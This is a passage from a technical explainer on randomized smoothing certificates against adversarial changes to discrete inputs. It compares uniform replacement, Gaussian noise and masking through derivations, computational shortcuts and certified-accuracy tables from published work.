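When each feature has K possible values, the noise leaves a feature unchanged with probability 1 − β and changes it to each of the K − 1 other values with probability α = β/(K − 1). Where x and $\tilde x$ differ, the noisy value can match x, $\tilde x$, or neither, whereas with binary features it must match one of them.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes these outcomes with two counts. Let i be the number of disputed features in which the noisy copy differs from x, and j the number in which it differs from $\tilde x$. Then r − i features match x, r − j match $\tilde x$, and the remaining i + j − r match neither. The number of ways to fill in the disputed features is

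$$N_r(i,j) = \binom{r}{i}\binom{i}{r-j}(K-2)^{\,i+j-r}.$$

The first binomial coefficient chooses the i features that differ from x, and the second chooses which of these match $\tilde x$. Each of the features that match neither input can take any of K − 2 values. Every such outcome has clean probability $\alpha^i(1-\beta)^{r-i}$ and perturbed probability $\alpha^j(1-\beta)^{r-j}$. The total masses are these probabilities multiplied by $N_r(i,j)$, and the likelihood ratio is

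$$\eta = \left(\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{j-i}.$$

DNA is a convenient example because each position holds one of four letters. Let β = 0.3, so that a letter stays the same with probability 0.7 and changes to each of the other three with probability 0.1. If the adversary has changed two letters, those two positions can hold 16 combinations of letters, which fall into six classes.

| Outcome at the two disputed positions | (i, j) | Combinations | Clean mass | Perturbed mass | Ratio |
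|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match x | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 49 |
| One matches x, one neither | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 7 |
| One matches each input | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Both match neither | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |
| One matches $\tilde x$, one neither | (2, 1) | 4 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 1/7 |
| Both match $\tilde x$ | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1/49 |

Two of the classes have a ratio of 1, so they merge into one region, which leaves five. In general, the ratio depends only on j − i, the number of features that match x minus the number that match $\tilde x$. This difference can be any whole number from −r to r, so there are 2r + 1 regions. With bits, each of the r features where x and $\tilde x$ differ must match one of them, so i + j = r. The difference then changes in steps of two, which leaves only r + 1 regions.

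In the DNA example, the first four rows of the table contain 0.95 of the clean mass and 0.23 of the perturbed mass. Bringing the perturbed mass to 0.5 takes another 0.27, which adds 0.27/7 ≈ 0.039 of clean mass, so certifying robustness to two changed letters requires a label probability above 0.989.

The number of regions does not grow with K. Changing five words in a text with a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 11 regions, as does changing five letters of DNA, although the regions have different masses. For photographs with 256 values per colour channel and β = 0.8, the three regions at r = 1 have clean masses of 0.200, 0.797 and 0.003. The largest region contains the copies whose value at the changed position matches neither image. These copies have a ratio of 1, so the worst classifier cannot use them to separate the two images, and a label probability of 0.697 is enough to certify one change.

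### From four days to 2.5 milliseconds

Lee and colleagues were the first to compute these certificates, and they used many more regions. They sorted noisy copies by u, the number of features out of all d in which a copy differs from x, and v, the number in which it differs from $\tilde x$. Each runs from 0 to d, so there could be (d + 1)² regions, or 22.7 billion for an ImageNet photograph. But u and v can't differ by more than r, so most combinations are impossible when r is small. At r = 7, up to about two million remain.

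Each region also required a sum. If t is the number of undisputed features that the noise has changed, then the region contains

$$\sum_{t}\binom{d-r}{t}(K-1)^t\,N_r(u-t,\ v-t)$$

noisy copies. For a fixed radius, the work of computing all the counts grows with the cube of d. On ImageNet it took about four days for each combination of β and r. Lee and colleagues tested five noise levels and radii up to seven, so a full set of thresholds would take 140 days on one machine, although the jobs can run in parallel. For the small black-and-white digits, each threshold took less than a second.

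Bojchevski and colleagues obtained the same certificate in 2.5 milliseconds, about 140 million times faster. They left the undisputed features out from the start. Lee's regions keep track of t, but t has no effect on the likelihood ratio, and

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-r}\binom{d-r}{t}\beta^t(1-\beta)^{d-r-t} = 1,$$

so adding up the regions that differ only in t makes every term that involves d disappear. The 2r + 1 regions that remain have exactly the masses derived above. In hindsight, the original program would have returned the same thresholds for an imaginary picture with only r features.

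For ImageNet, the gain matters less than it might seem, because the slow calculation happens only once and the thresholds can be stored. But the slower method was impractical for larger inputs. A graph with n nodes has n² possible links, so the citation network Cora-ML, with 2,810 papers, would have needed up to 62 trillion regions. With the shorter list, certifying against ten altered links takes only eleven regions. Bojchevski and colleagues certified this network against changes to the words recorded for each paper in 0.54 seconds per paper, most of it spent running the base classifier on noisy copies.

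### Rounding errors

An arithmetic error can produce a false certificate. If rounding lowers the threshold for four flips from 0.99275 to 0.992, an image with a label probability of 0.9925 receives a certified radius of 4. But for the worst classifier with that label probability, four flips lower the probability to 0.496, which is below one half, so the radius is not proven. The thresholds for larger radii are closer together and closer to 1, so even smaller errors can produce false certificates there.

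The long list of regions made such errors likely. At β = 0.8, the probability that the noise leaves all 150,528 values of a photograph unchanged is about $10^{-105{,}215}$. The smallest positive number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is about $5\times10^{-324}$, so the computer stores the probability as zero. The number of copies in a region can also be too large to store, and multiplying the two then gives a meaningless result.

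Programmers usually avoid this by working with logarithms, but Lee and colleagues warn that the results are then approximations with uncontrolled error. The logarithm of the probability above is about −242,265. In 32-bit arithmetic, which is common in machine learning, a number of that size is accurate only to within 1/128, so the probability recovered from it can be wrong by 0.8%, more than the whole error allowance for four flips at β = 0.2. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error per number is only around one part in $10^{11}$, but the sums include millions of such numbers, and a proof would need a bound on their combined error.

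Lee and colleagues therefore calculated in whole numbers. They chose noise levels that are whole percentages, so that every probability is a fraction with denominator $(100(K-1))^d$, and worked only with the numerators. For ImageNet this denominator has about 663,000 digits, which is much of the reason the calculation took four days. Finally, they rounded the threshold up at the twentieth decimal place, which is safe for the same reason that underestimating p is.

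The short list makes exact arithmetic easy. At β = 0.2, the masses for r disputed bits are whole numbers divided by $5^r$, and the first four thresholds are exactly 7/8, 31/32, 127/128 and 3971/4000. Bojchevski and colleagues still used a high-precision arithmetic library. Some of their graph experiments add links with a probability of 0.00002, and the probability of seventy such additions is too small to represent with 64-bit floating-point numbers.

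### Faster but looser bounds

Before this shortcut, one could also save time by accepting a weaker bound. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues took this route in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using f-Divergences* (2020). An f-divergence is a single number that measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For the clean and perturbed masses it has the form

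$$D_f(\tilde\mu\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_z \mu(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{\tilde\mu(z)}{\mu(z)}\right),$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the best-known member of the family.

The exact method considers only the distributions that noise can produce from inputs in the ball. As *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) explains, Dvijotham and colleagues enlarge this set to all distributions whose divergence from the clean input's distribution stays within a limit. Finding the lowest label probability over the larger set is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve quickly without listing regions. The result is still a valid lower bound because the larger set includes every distribution the adversary can cause, but it can be too low because the set also includes others.

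Each flipped bit adds (1 − 2β) ln((1 − β)/β) to the KL divergence, which is 0.83 at β = 0.2. For a classifier with p = 0.95 and one altered pixel, some distribution within that divergence raises the error rate tenfold, from 5% to 50%, so the KL bound is just under 0.50 and the certificate fails. But one altered pixel can make any noisy copy at most four times as likely, so the error rate can rise to at most 20% and the exact bound is 0.80.

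With the KL divergence alone, certifying one, two, three and four flips requires label probabilities of 0.9502, 0.9910, 0.9983 and 0.9997, compared with exact thresholds of 0.875, 0.96875, 0.99219 and 0.99275. At large radii, each extra flip divides the permitted error rate by about 2.3 in the exact calculation and about 5.3 in the KL version, so the KL bound certifies only about half the radius when the label probability is very close to 1.

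Other members of the family lose nothing. The hockey-stick divergences use f(t) = max(0, t − λ), with one divergence for each λ ≥ 0. Writing $H_\lambda$ for the divergence between the clean and perturbed masses, every λ gives the lower bound

$$1 - \lambda(1-p) - H_\lambda,$$

which is the dual bound of the linear program in another form. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the full set of hockey-stick divergences always recovers the optimal certificate. But these divergences are harder to estimate in general, so they used them only for Gaussian noise and relied on KL and the related Rényi divergences elsewhere.

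Bojchevski and colleagues compared the certified accuracies on ImageNet with 256 values per feature. They copied the figures for the two earlier methods from the original papers, so differences between the base classifiers may account for part of the gap. The times cover only calculating the certificate once the label probability is known.

| Method | Time | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
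| f-divergences (Dvijotham and colleagues) | 28 ms | 36% | 22% | 14% | 0% |
| Exact, up to (d + 1)² regions (Lee and colleagues) | 4 days | 54% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| Exact, 2r + 1 regions (Bojchevski and colleagues) | 2.5 ms | 54% | 34% | 24% | 18% |

A looser bound that took 28 milliseconds to compute was reasonable when the alternative took four days. Once the exact bound could be computed in 2.5 milliseconds, there was no longer a reason to accept the looser one for uniform replacement.

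The divergence method remains useful where nobody can list the regions. Dvijotham and colleagues designed it for arbitrary noise and also applied it to audio. It requires an upper bound on the divergence over all permitted attacks, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* notes that they could supply one for some families of noise only when the adversary's budget used the same measure of distance as the noise. *CRFL* (2021) applies the framework to federated learning, in which many participants train a model together and some may try to plant a hidden flaw. It adds the noise to the model's parameters instead of its inputs, and the KL divergence gives a certificate in closed form.

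## How does this differ from Gaussian smoothing?

Most research on randomized smoothing concerns real-valued inputs and Gaussian noise, which adds to each feature an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The adversary's budget is then a limit on the ℓ2 (straight-line) distance between the original and altered inputs. The certificate comes from the same lemma, but the calculation ends in a short formula instead of a list of regions. When the inputs are bits, both certificates can apply to the same classifier, and the discrete one is never weaker.

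### The Gaussian certificate

Let $\delta = \tilde x - x$ be the adversary's change and $\|\delta\|$ its length. With continuous noise, probability densities take the place of masses. The likelihood ratio of a noisy copy z is

$$\eta(z) = \frac{\exp(-\|z-x\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\exp(-\|z-\tilde x\|^2/2\sigma^2)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|^2 - 2\,\delta^{\top}(z-x)}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This depends on z only through $\delta^{\top}(z-x)$. Dividing that term by $\|\delta\|$ gives t, the distance the noise has moved the copy from x in the direction of $\tilde x$. The ratio falls steadily as t grows. Movement at right angles to δ does not affect the ratio, just as undisputed pixels do not affect it in Hamming space.

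The worst classifier accepts copies in decreasing order of the ratio, which means increasing order of t, until their clean mass reaches p, so it accepts every copy with t below some cutoff c. These copies are all the points on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, a region called a half-space.

Write Φ(u) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most u. Starting from the clean input, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the half-space has clean mass Φ(c/σ). Setting this equal to p gives $c = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Starting from the perturbed input, t has the same spread but its mean is $\|\delta\|$, so the lowest possible label probability is

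$$\rho(p) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The bound exceeds one half when $\|\delta\|$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is the certified radius. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.645 and the radius is 0.82. The bound is 0.74 at distance 0.5 and 0.36 at distance 1.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this radius is black-box tight, meaning that for any longer perturbation, some base classifier has the same label probability at x but causes the smoothed label to change. That classifier is a two-label linear classifier, which divides space with a flat boundary. Smoothing such a classifier leaves all its answers unchanged, and the certified radius equals the actual distance from x to the boundary.

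As with discrete noise, knowing something about the rival labels can enlarge the radius. If no rival has a label probability above p′, the radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p')\right).$$

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the certified radius can be positive even when the top class's probability p is below one half. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and a runner-up probability p′ = 0.2, the radius is 0.18, whereas the rule that requires p > 1/2 certifies nothing.

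The Gaussian bound also limits how fast $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on how fast their outputs can change, the limit is 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. The value of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ needed for certification therefore rises by the same amount with each unit of distance. The increases for bit flips are much less regular. For β = 0.2, the thresholds for one to five flips rise by 1.15, 0.71, 0.56, 0.03 and 0.30 on the same scale.

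### Where the ties come from

| | Gaussian noise on real inputs | Uniform replacement on discrete inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the noise | Shifts every feature a little | Replaces a share β of the features entirely |
| Likelihood ratio | Varies smoothly along the direction of attack | At most 2r + 1 values, each with many ties |
| Worst classifier | Accepts a half-space | Accepts whole regions and part of one more |
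| Lower bound | A closed formula | A finite sum |
| Certified radius | Any real number | A whole number |
| Symmetry | Rotations of the space | Reordering features and renaming their values |

Symmetry makes both calculations manageable. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so we can rotate any attack until it changes only the first coordinate. The problem then involves a single number, however many pixels the adversary altered. Hamming space has no such rotations. We can reorder features and rename values to bring the r changed features to the front, but all r remain in the problem, so the discrete bound is a sum over counts.

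Neither bound includes the total number of features, d, so a fixed radius may seem less impressive for a large image than for a small one. Cohen and colleagues respond that higher-resolution images can tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. This allows a larger σ, which gives a larger radius.

Tied ratios can also occur in continuous space. Lee and colleagues introduce their method with uniform noise, which moves each real-valued feature by a random amount between −γ and γ. The noisy copies of x fill a cube around x evenly, and the copies of $\tilde x$ fill an identical cube around $\tilde x$. As in the earlier example with a single number, the likelihood ratio has only three values: infinity in the first cube alone, 1 where the cubes overlap, and 0 in the second cube alone.

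Let V be the share of the first cube that lies outside the second. By the same reasoning as in that example, the bound is p − V, or zero if V is larger than p. Suppose the adversary's budget is an ℓ1 distance s, the sum of the absolute changes to all features. V is largest, at s/(2γ), when the whole change is in one feature. The bound is therefore above one half when s is below γ(2p − 1). For γ = 1 and p = 0.95, the certified radius is 0.9.

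Lee and colleagues consider this radius inadequate because it can never exceed γ. Even when p = 1, the base classifier may return any label outside the first cube, where most noisy copies of a distant $\tilde x$ fall. Gaussian noise, by contrast, can move a copy anywhere, and random bit flips can produce any string of bits, so with either one, a label probability of exactly 1 would certify every radius.

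Even in a discrete space, whether outcomes share a likelihood ratio depends on the noise. If every bit had its own flip probability, two inputs that differ in r bits could produce $2^r$ different ratios, one for each combination of flips, or about a million regions when r is 20. Uniform replacement avoids this by treating all features alike.

The closed formula also comes from the Gaussian noise, not from the continuity of the space. *UniCR* (Hong, Wang and Hong, 2022) provides a certification procedure for any continuous noise, including mixtures for which a formula would be difficult to derive. It estimates the distribution of the likelihood ratio by simulation and scales a candidate perturbation until the certificate is just about to fail. It then searches over directions for the shortest such perturbation. This takes less than ten seconds per image, and the radii closely match the known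 formulas where those exist. But the radii are approximations, and they will be too large if the search misses the shortest perturbation.

### Rounding Gaussian noise to bits

A string of d bits is also a point in d-dimensional space. Flipping a bit moves one coordinate by 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem r flips move the input a distance of √r. A Gaussian certificate with radius R therefore covers r flips whenever √r is below R, without any discrete theory.

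To compare the two approaches fairly, one needs to know which σ corresponds to which β. Lee and colleagues found an exact match. Add Gaussian noise to a string of bits, then round each coordinate to 1 if it is above one half and to 0 otherwise. A 0 turns into a 1 if the noise is above 0.5, and a 1 turns into a 0 if the noise is below −0.5. Both happen with probability

$$\beta = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma}\right),$$

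independently for each coordinate, so the result is exactly bit-flip noise. A flip probability of β = 0.2 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.594.

Suppose a base classifier f reads bits. We can smooth it by flipping bits directly, or by adding Gaussian noise and treating the rounding as the classifier's first step. Either way, f receives the same random strings with the same probabilities, so each label has the same probability and the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at every string of bits.

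The certificates differ because they search different sets of candidates for the worst classifier. The Gaussian certificate considers every classifier that reads the real-valued noisy copies. The discrete certificate considers only classifiers that read the rounded copies. Each of these, with rounding as its first step, also belongs to the Gaussian set. Since the discrete certificate minimises over a smaller set, its bound can't be lower:

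$$\rho_{\text{discrete}}(p) \ge \rho_{\text{Gaussian}}(p) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } r.$$

In terms of hypothesis testing, rounding discards information, so it can't make the clean and perturbed inputs easier to tell apart.

When p = 0.95, β = 0.2 and the adversary changes one pixel from 0 to 1, the worst Gaussian classifier rejects every copy in which the noisy pixel is above 0.977. These are 5% of the clean copies but 51.5% of the perturbed ones, so the label probability at the perturbed input can fall to 0.485 and the certificate fails.

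A classifier that reads rounded copies can't use this cutoff, because 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1. The pixel rounds to 1 in 20% of the clean copies and 80% of the perturbed ones. With an error allowance of 5%, the worst classifier can reject only a quarter of the copies that round to 1. It therefore loses a quarter of the 80%, and the bound is 0.80, as in the earlier calculation. At p = 0.8, the Gaussian cutoff falls exactly at one half, so rounding removes no information that the worst classifier would have used, and both bounds equal 0.2.

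The Gaussian certificate is weaker on bits entirely because of the additional classifiers. Its ball also contains points that aren't strings of bits, such as an image with a pixel value of 0.3, but removing them would not raise the bound, because the bound is the same for every perturbation of a given length.

With σ ≈ 0.594, the Gaussian certificate requires label probabilities of about 0.954, 0.991 and 0.998 to certify one, two and three flips, while the discrete certificate requires 0.875, 0.969 and 0.992. To certify four flips, the base classifier may be wrong on 0.73% of noisy copies under the discrete certificate, but on only 0.04% under the Gaussian one. At large radii, each extra flip divides the permitted error rate by about 4.1 under the Gaussian certificate and by 2.3 under the discrete one, so the discrete certificate covers about 1.7 times as many flips when the label probability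 is very close to 1.

Rounding preserves the Gaussian guarantee because it treats a noisy copy the same way whichever input the copy came from. Discarding some of the copies, however, can invalidate a certificate, as *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows. In one of its examples, the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the system keeps only copies on which the model is more than 90% confident. At the input −0.1, the leading label receives 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

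The formula fails because the share of copies that pass the filter also changes as the input moves. Khilji and colleagues correct this by dividing each label's votes by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones. In the example, this gives a radius of exactly 0.1. They also prove that the ordinary formula remains valid if the set of retained copies is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

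### Results on digits and photographs

Lee and colleagues measured the difference on black-and-white handwritten digits. They trained one network on bit-flip noise and certified it both ways, then trained a second on Gaussian noise and certified it with the Gaussian certificate. The table shows certified accuracy at each radius, in percent.

| Noise in training | Certificate | Mean radius | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 | r = 7 |
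|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | Discrete | 3.456 | 92.1 | 77.4 | 53.9 | 52.4 | 35.7 | 20.2 | 9.7 |
| Bit flips | Gaussian | 1.799 | 83.0 | 55.7 | 27.2 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 2.378 | 88.4 | 70.1 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first two rows describe the same network, with the same answers and label probabilities. Changing only the calculation nearly doubles the mean radius. The largest difference in certified accuracy is 40.5 points, at four flips. The discrete threshold hardly rises between three flips and four, while the Gaussian threshold rises enough to cut the permitted error rate to about a fifth of what it was at three.

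The zeros at six flips result from the limited number of samples. Lee and colleagues estimated each label probability p from 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Even if the network labels every copy correctly, this shows with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993. The Gaussian certificate for six flips requires 0.99998, so no image could pass. With the same number of copies, the discrete certificate can certify up to nine flips.

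The network trained on Gaussian noise does better under the Gaussian certificate than the network trained on bit flips. A likely reason is that it receives the unrounded copies. A pixel value of 1.4 is better evidence of an original 1 than a value of 0.6, and this helps an ordinary classifier as well as the worst one. Rounding removes this information, which could have raised the label probability. On these digits, the discrete method is still ahead at every radius because its stronger certificate more than makes up for the loss.

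A mean radius on its own can mislead. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large mean radius, and found that training methods often raise the mean by improving easy inputs while robustness on hard ones declines. The digit results don't depend on the mean, since the certified accuracies rank the methods in the same order from one flip to five.

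Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs with each kind of noise and reported the best result at each radius. Here r is the number of changed colour values, each of which can change to any of 255 others. With values scaled from 0 to 1, r changes move the image a Euclidean distance of at most √r, so a Gaussian radius again gives a certificate in Hamming distance.

| Noise and certificate | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 | r = 6 | r = 7 |
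|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform replacement | 53.8 | 39.4 | 33.8 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 17.6 |
| Gaussian | 37.2 | 29.2 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 15.4 | 13.8 |

The rounding argument doesn't guarantee this advantage, because it applies only to bits and to a single base classifier. The comparison here is between different networks trained on different noise, so the advantage is an experimental finding. The gap shrinks from 16.6 points at one change to 3.8 at seven.

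The comparison measures robustness in Hamming distance, which favours discrete noise. Suppose an adversary brightens every colour value in a photograph by one step out of 255. This changes all 150,528 features, far more than any discrete certificate in the table covers. But the image moves only 1.52 in ℓ2 distance, which is within the Gaussian radius of 2 at which Cohen and colleagues certified 19% of test photographs. Gaussian smoothing is the better choice against faint changes spread across a whole image, while discrete noise is better against a few changes of any size. Gaussian smoothing cannot be applied directly to categories such as words, because adding 0.3 to a word has no meaning.

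### Gaussian smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Gaussian smoothing remains one of the two leading ways to certify ℓ2 robustness. The other, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), is to build networks whose outputs provably can't change faster than a fixed rate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which scales such networks to a billion parameters, argues against smoothing because smoothing's guarantees hold only with high probability and require thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per image, whereas the guarantees for these networks are certain.

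Several groups are trying to reduce this computation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the runs with a calculation that treats the network as approximately linear near the input. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. However, its confidence bound applies to the approximated label probability, so the certificate depends on the accuracy of the approximation. The method also uses derivatives with respect to the input, which don't exist for discrete inputs.

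*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* weakens the guarantee instead. Its certificate needs less computation but may be wrong for a particular input. On average, at most 5% of all inputs are certified even though an adversary has changed their label. On ImageNet at distance 0.14, standard smoothing certified 70.1% of images using 2,000 runs per image. The paper's method certified 56.1%, using 50 runs to choose the label and one for the certificate.

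Certified accuracy has risen since 2019, mainly because researchers now pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that this approach certifies 64.4% of ImageNet photographs at distance 0.5 and 52.4% at distance 1, compared with 49% and 37% for Cohen and colleagues. On handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) raised certified accuracy at distance 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0% by training the classifier to tolerate the diffusion model's errors.

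The choice of σ still involves a trade-off between accuracy without an attack and certified accuracy at larger distances. In the ImageNet tests by Sun, Mao and Vechev, σ = 0.5 gave 74.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% certified accuracy at distance 2, while σ = 1 gave 56.0% and 24.0%. Their own method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ separately for each image, and they proved that the certificate remains valid as long as this choice is constant throughout the certified ball. After further training, their method reached 74.0% without an attack and 17.0% at distance 2.

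These advances have also narrowed the gap with discrete noise. A Gaussian radius of 1 covers any change to one colour value, so the newer figure of 52.4% can be compared with the 53.8% that Lee and colleagues obtained with uniform replacement in 2019. However, the newer system's diffusion model and classifier together have 857 million parameters, many times more than the ResNet-50 that Lee and colleagues used.

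## Is it better to replace features at random or to hide them?

Under uniform replacement, the base classifier cannot distinguish original features from random ones. In a photograph smoothed at β = 0.8, one colour value in five is original and the other four are random. Masking instead replaces features with a special "missing" symbol, so the classifier can treat every other value as original. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, certified twice as many pixels this way on handwritten digits as Lee and colleagues had with random flips. Yet *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* proves that at the same label probability and the same β, uniform replacement certifies at least as many changes as masking. The results are compatible because the label probability itself depends on the type of noise.

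### The masking certificate

Here the noise hides each feature independently with probability β and leaves the others unchanged, while the adversary has changed r features. If a noisy copy of the clean input shows the clean value of even one of these r features, the perturbed input produces that copy with probability zero, so its likelihood ratio is infinite. If all r features are hidden, both inputs produce the copy with the same probability, so the ratio is 1.

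Copies that hide all r features have a total clean mass of $\beta^r$, and copies that show at least one have the remaining $1-\beta^r$. As with uniform noise on a single number, the bound is p minus the clean mass that the perturbed input cannot produce:

$$\rho(p) = \max\{0,\ p - (1-\beta^r)\}.$$

The certified radius is the largest r for which $\beta^r > 1 - p + \tau$, where τ is the decision threshold. With β = 0.8, p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, two changes can lower the probability by 0.36, to 0.59, which is still above the threshold. Three changes can lower it by 0.488, to 0.462, which is below the threshold, so the certified radius is 2. The certificate for uniform replacement requires listing up to 2r + 1 regions, whereas this one can be worked out on a pocket calculator.

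### What a label probability of 1 guarantees

Even if the base classifier labels every masked copy of the clean input correctly, the bound for $r$ changes is only $\beta^r$. At β = 0.8 this is 0.512 for three changes and 0.410 for four, so with a threshold of one half the certified radius cannot exceed 3. The limit is 6 at β = 0.9 and 68 at β = 0.99. At β = 0.5 or below, masking cannot certify even one change.

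The limit exists because masking never gives the base classifier a value that isn't in the input. Suppose a classifier returns "7" for every copy of a certain image unless at least one of four pixels that are black in the original appears white. Those pixels are never white in masked copies of the original, so p is exactly 1. After an adversary paints all four white, 59% of masked copies show at least one of them, and the smoothed classifier no longer returns "7".

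Under uniform replacement, the noise sometimes turns those pixels white, so this classifier would err on some noisy copies of the clean image and p would fall below 1. With uniform replacement, p = 1 certifies every radius, but only a classifier that gives every possible input the same label can reach it. This unlimited radius matters less in practice than what happens when p is just below 1, where uniform replacement can still certify radii that masking cannot.

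Lowering the decision threshold $\tau$ relaxes the limit on masking, because the condition at $p = 1$ becomes $\beta^r > \tau$. Safety filters with very low thresholds can therefore use masking with light noise. At $\tau = 0.000046$, the threshold of one such filter, masking with $\beta = 0.25$ can certify up to seven changes.

### Keeping a fixed number of pixels

Levine and Feizi fixed the number of visible features instead of hiding each one independently. Their noise chooses k of the d pixels at random, shows those, and hides the rest. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ possible choices, of which $\binom{d-r}{k}$ avoid all r changed pixels, so the probability of showing at least one changed pixel is

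$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

Levine and Feizi proved that no label probability can rise or fall by more than Δ, the probability that the k randomly chosen pixels left visible include a changed one. Their argument needs no hypothesis test. When the same k pixels are visible in the clean and perturbed images and none of them was changed, the two masked images are identical, so the base classifier gives them the same label. Its labels for the two images therefore differ with probability at most Δ.

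For a handwritten digit with d = 784 pixels, k = 45 and r = 8, Δ is about 0.38. The smoothed classifier is therefore robust to any change of eight pixels if the base classifier is right on more than 88% of masked copies. Hiding each pixel independently, with the same average number visible (β = 0.943), gives almost the same Δ.

Their results on the MNIST digits show a trade-off in the choice of k. The median certified radius in this table is the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The last column follows from the formula for Δ with p = 1 and a threshold of one half.

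| Visible pixels k | Accuracy without an attack | Median certified radius | Limit at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

With ten visible pixels, the certificate would allow a radius of 52, but too little of the image is visible for the base classifier to reach a high label probability. With 100 visible pixels, it classifies nearly every digit correctly, but if a handful of pixels are changed, at least one of them is likely to be visible. At k = 45, the median certified radius of 8 is already close to the limit of 11, so a better base classifier could raise it by at most three pixels unless k also changed.

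The smoothed classifier also withstood an actual attack better than earlier defences. The attack, called Pointwise, had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat it, compared with 22 for the most robust earlier model in the comparison and 9 for an ordinary network. These figures come from only 275 images, because each step of the attack required 10,000 runs of the base classifier.

Masking reduced accuracy more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, showing 75 of the 1,024 pixels gave a median certified radius of 7 and 78.3% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for an unprotected network of the same design. The base classifier had memorised much of its training data even though it never saw a complete picture. It labelled 99.3% of masked training images correctly but only 74.1% of masked test images. This overfitting reduces the radius because the certificate depends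 on the label probability for new images.

### Masking against uniform replacement on images

By hiding pixels, Levine and Feizi got a median certified radius of 8 pixels on MNIST, against 4 for uniform replacement. On ImageNet, with 1,000 of 50,176 pixels visible, the medians were 16 and 1. They took the uniform replacement figures from Lee and colleagues' published results, and the test conditions differed. Lee and colleagues had reduced the MNIST digits to black and white, so their adversary had only one alternative value for each pixel, while Levine and Feizi kept the shades of grey and allowed any change. On ImageNet, Lee and colleagues counted the red, green and blue values of a pixel as three features, so their median of 1 covers a change to one colour value in one pixel, while Levine and Feizi's 16 covers changes to all three values in 16 pixels. The number of noisy copies also differed,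 but Levine and Feizi repeated their best runs with Lee and colleagues' sampling settings and got the same medians.

In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on the same test images and in the same unit. For Gaussian noise and uniform replacement, they counted one changed pixel as three changed colour values. The table shows certified accuracy in percent.

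| Dataset and noise | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 11.8 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform replacement | 18.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, masking | 70.4 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian | 22.6 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, uniform replacement | 33.8 | 10.4 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet, masking | 60.2 | 59.6 | 58.6 |

Masking does much better than uniform replacement, partly because changes under uniform replacement are counted in colour values rather than pixels. A certificate for five pixels must therefore cover 15 colour values. One could instead replace whole pixels, treating each as a single feature with $256^3$ (about 16.8 million) possible colours. At the same β, the certificate would then be almost the same as for masking, and the two methods would differ only in the label probability.

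### At equal p, random replacement certifies more

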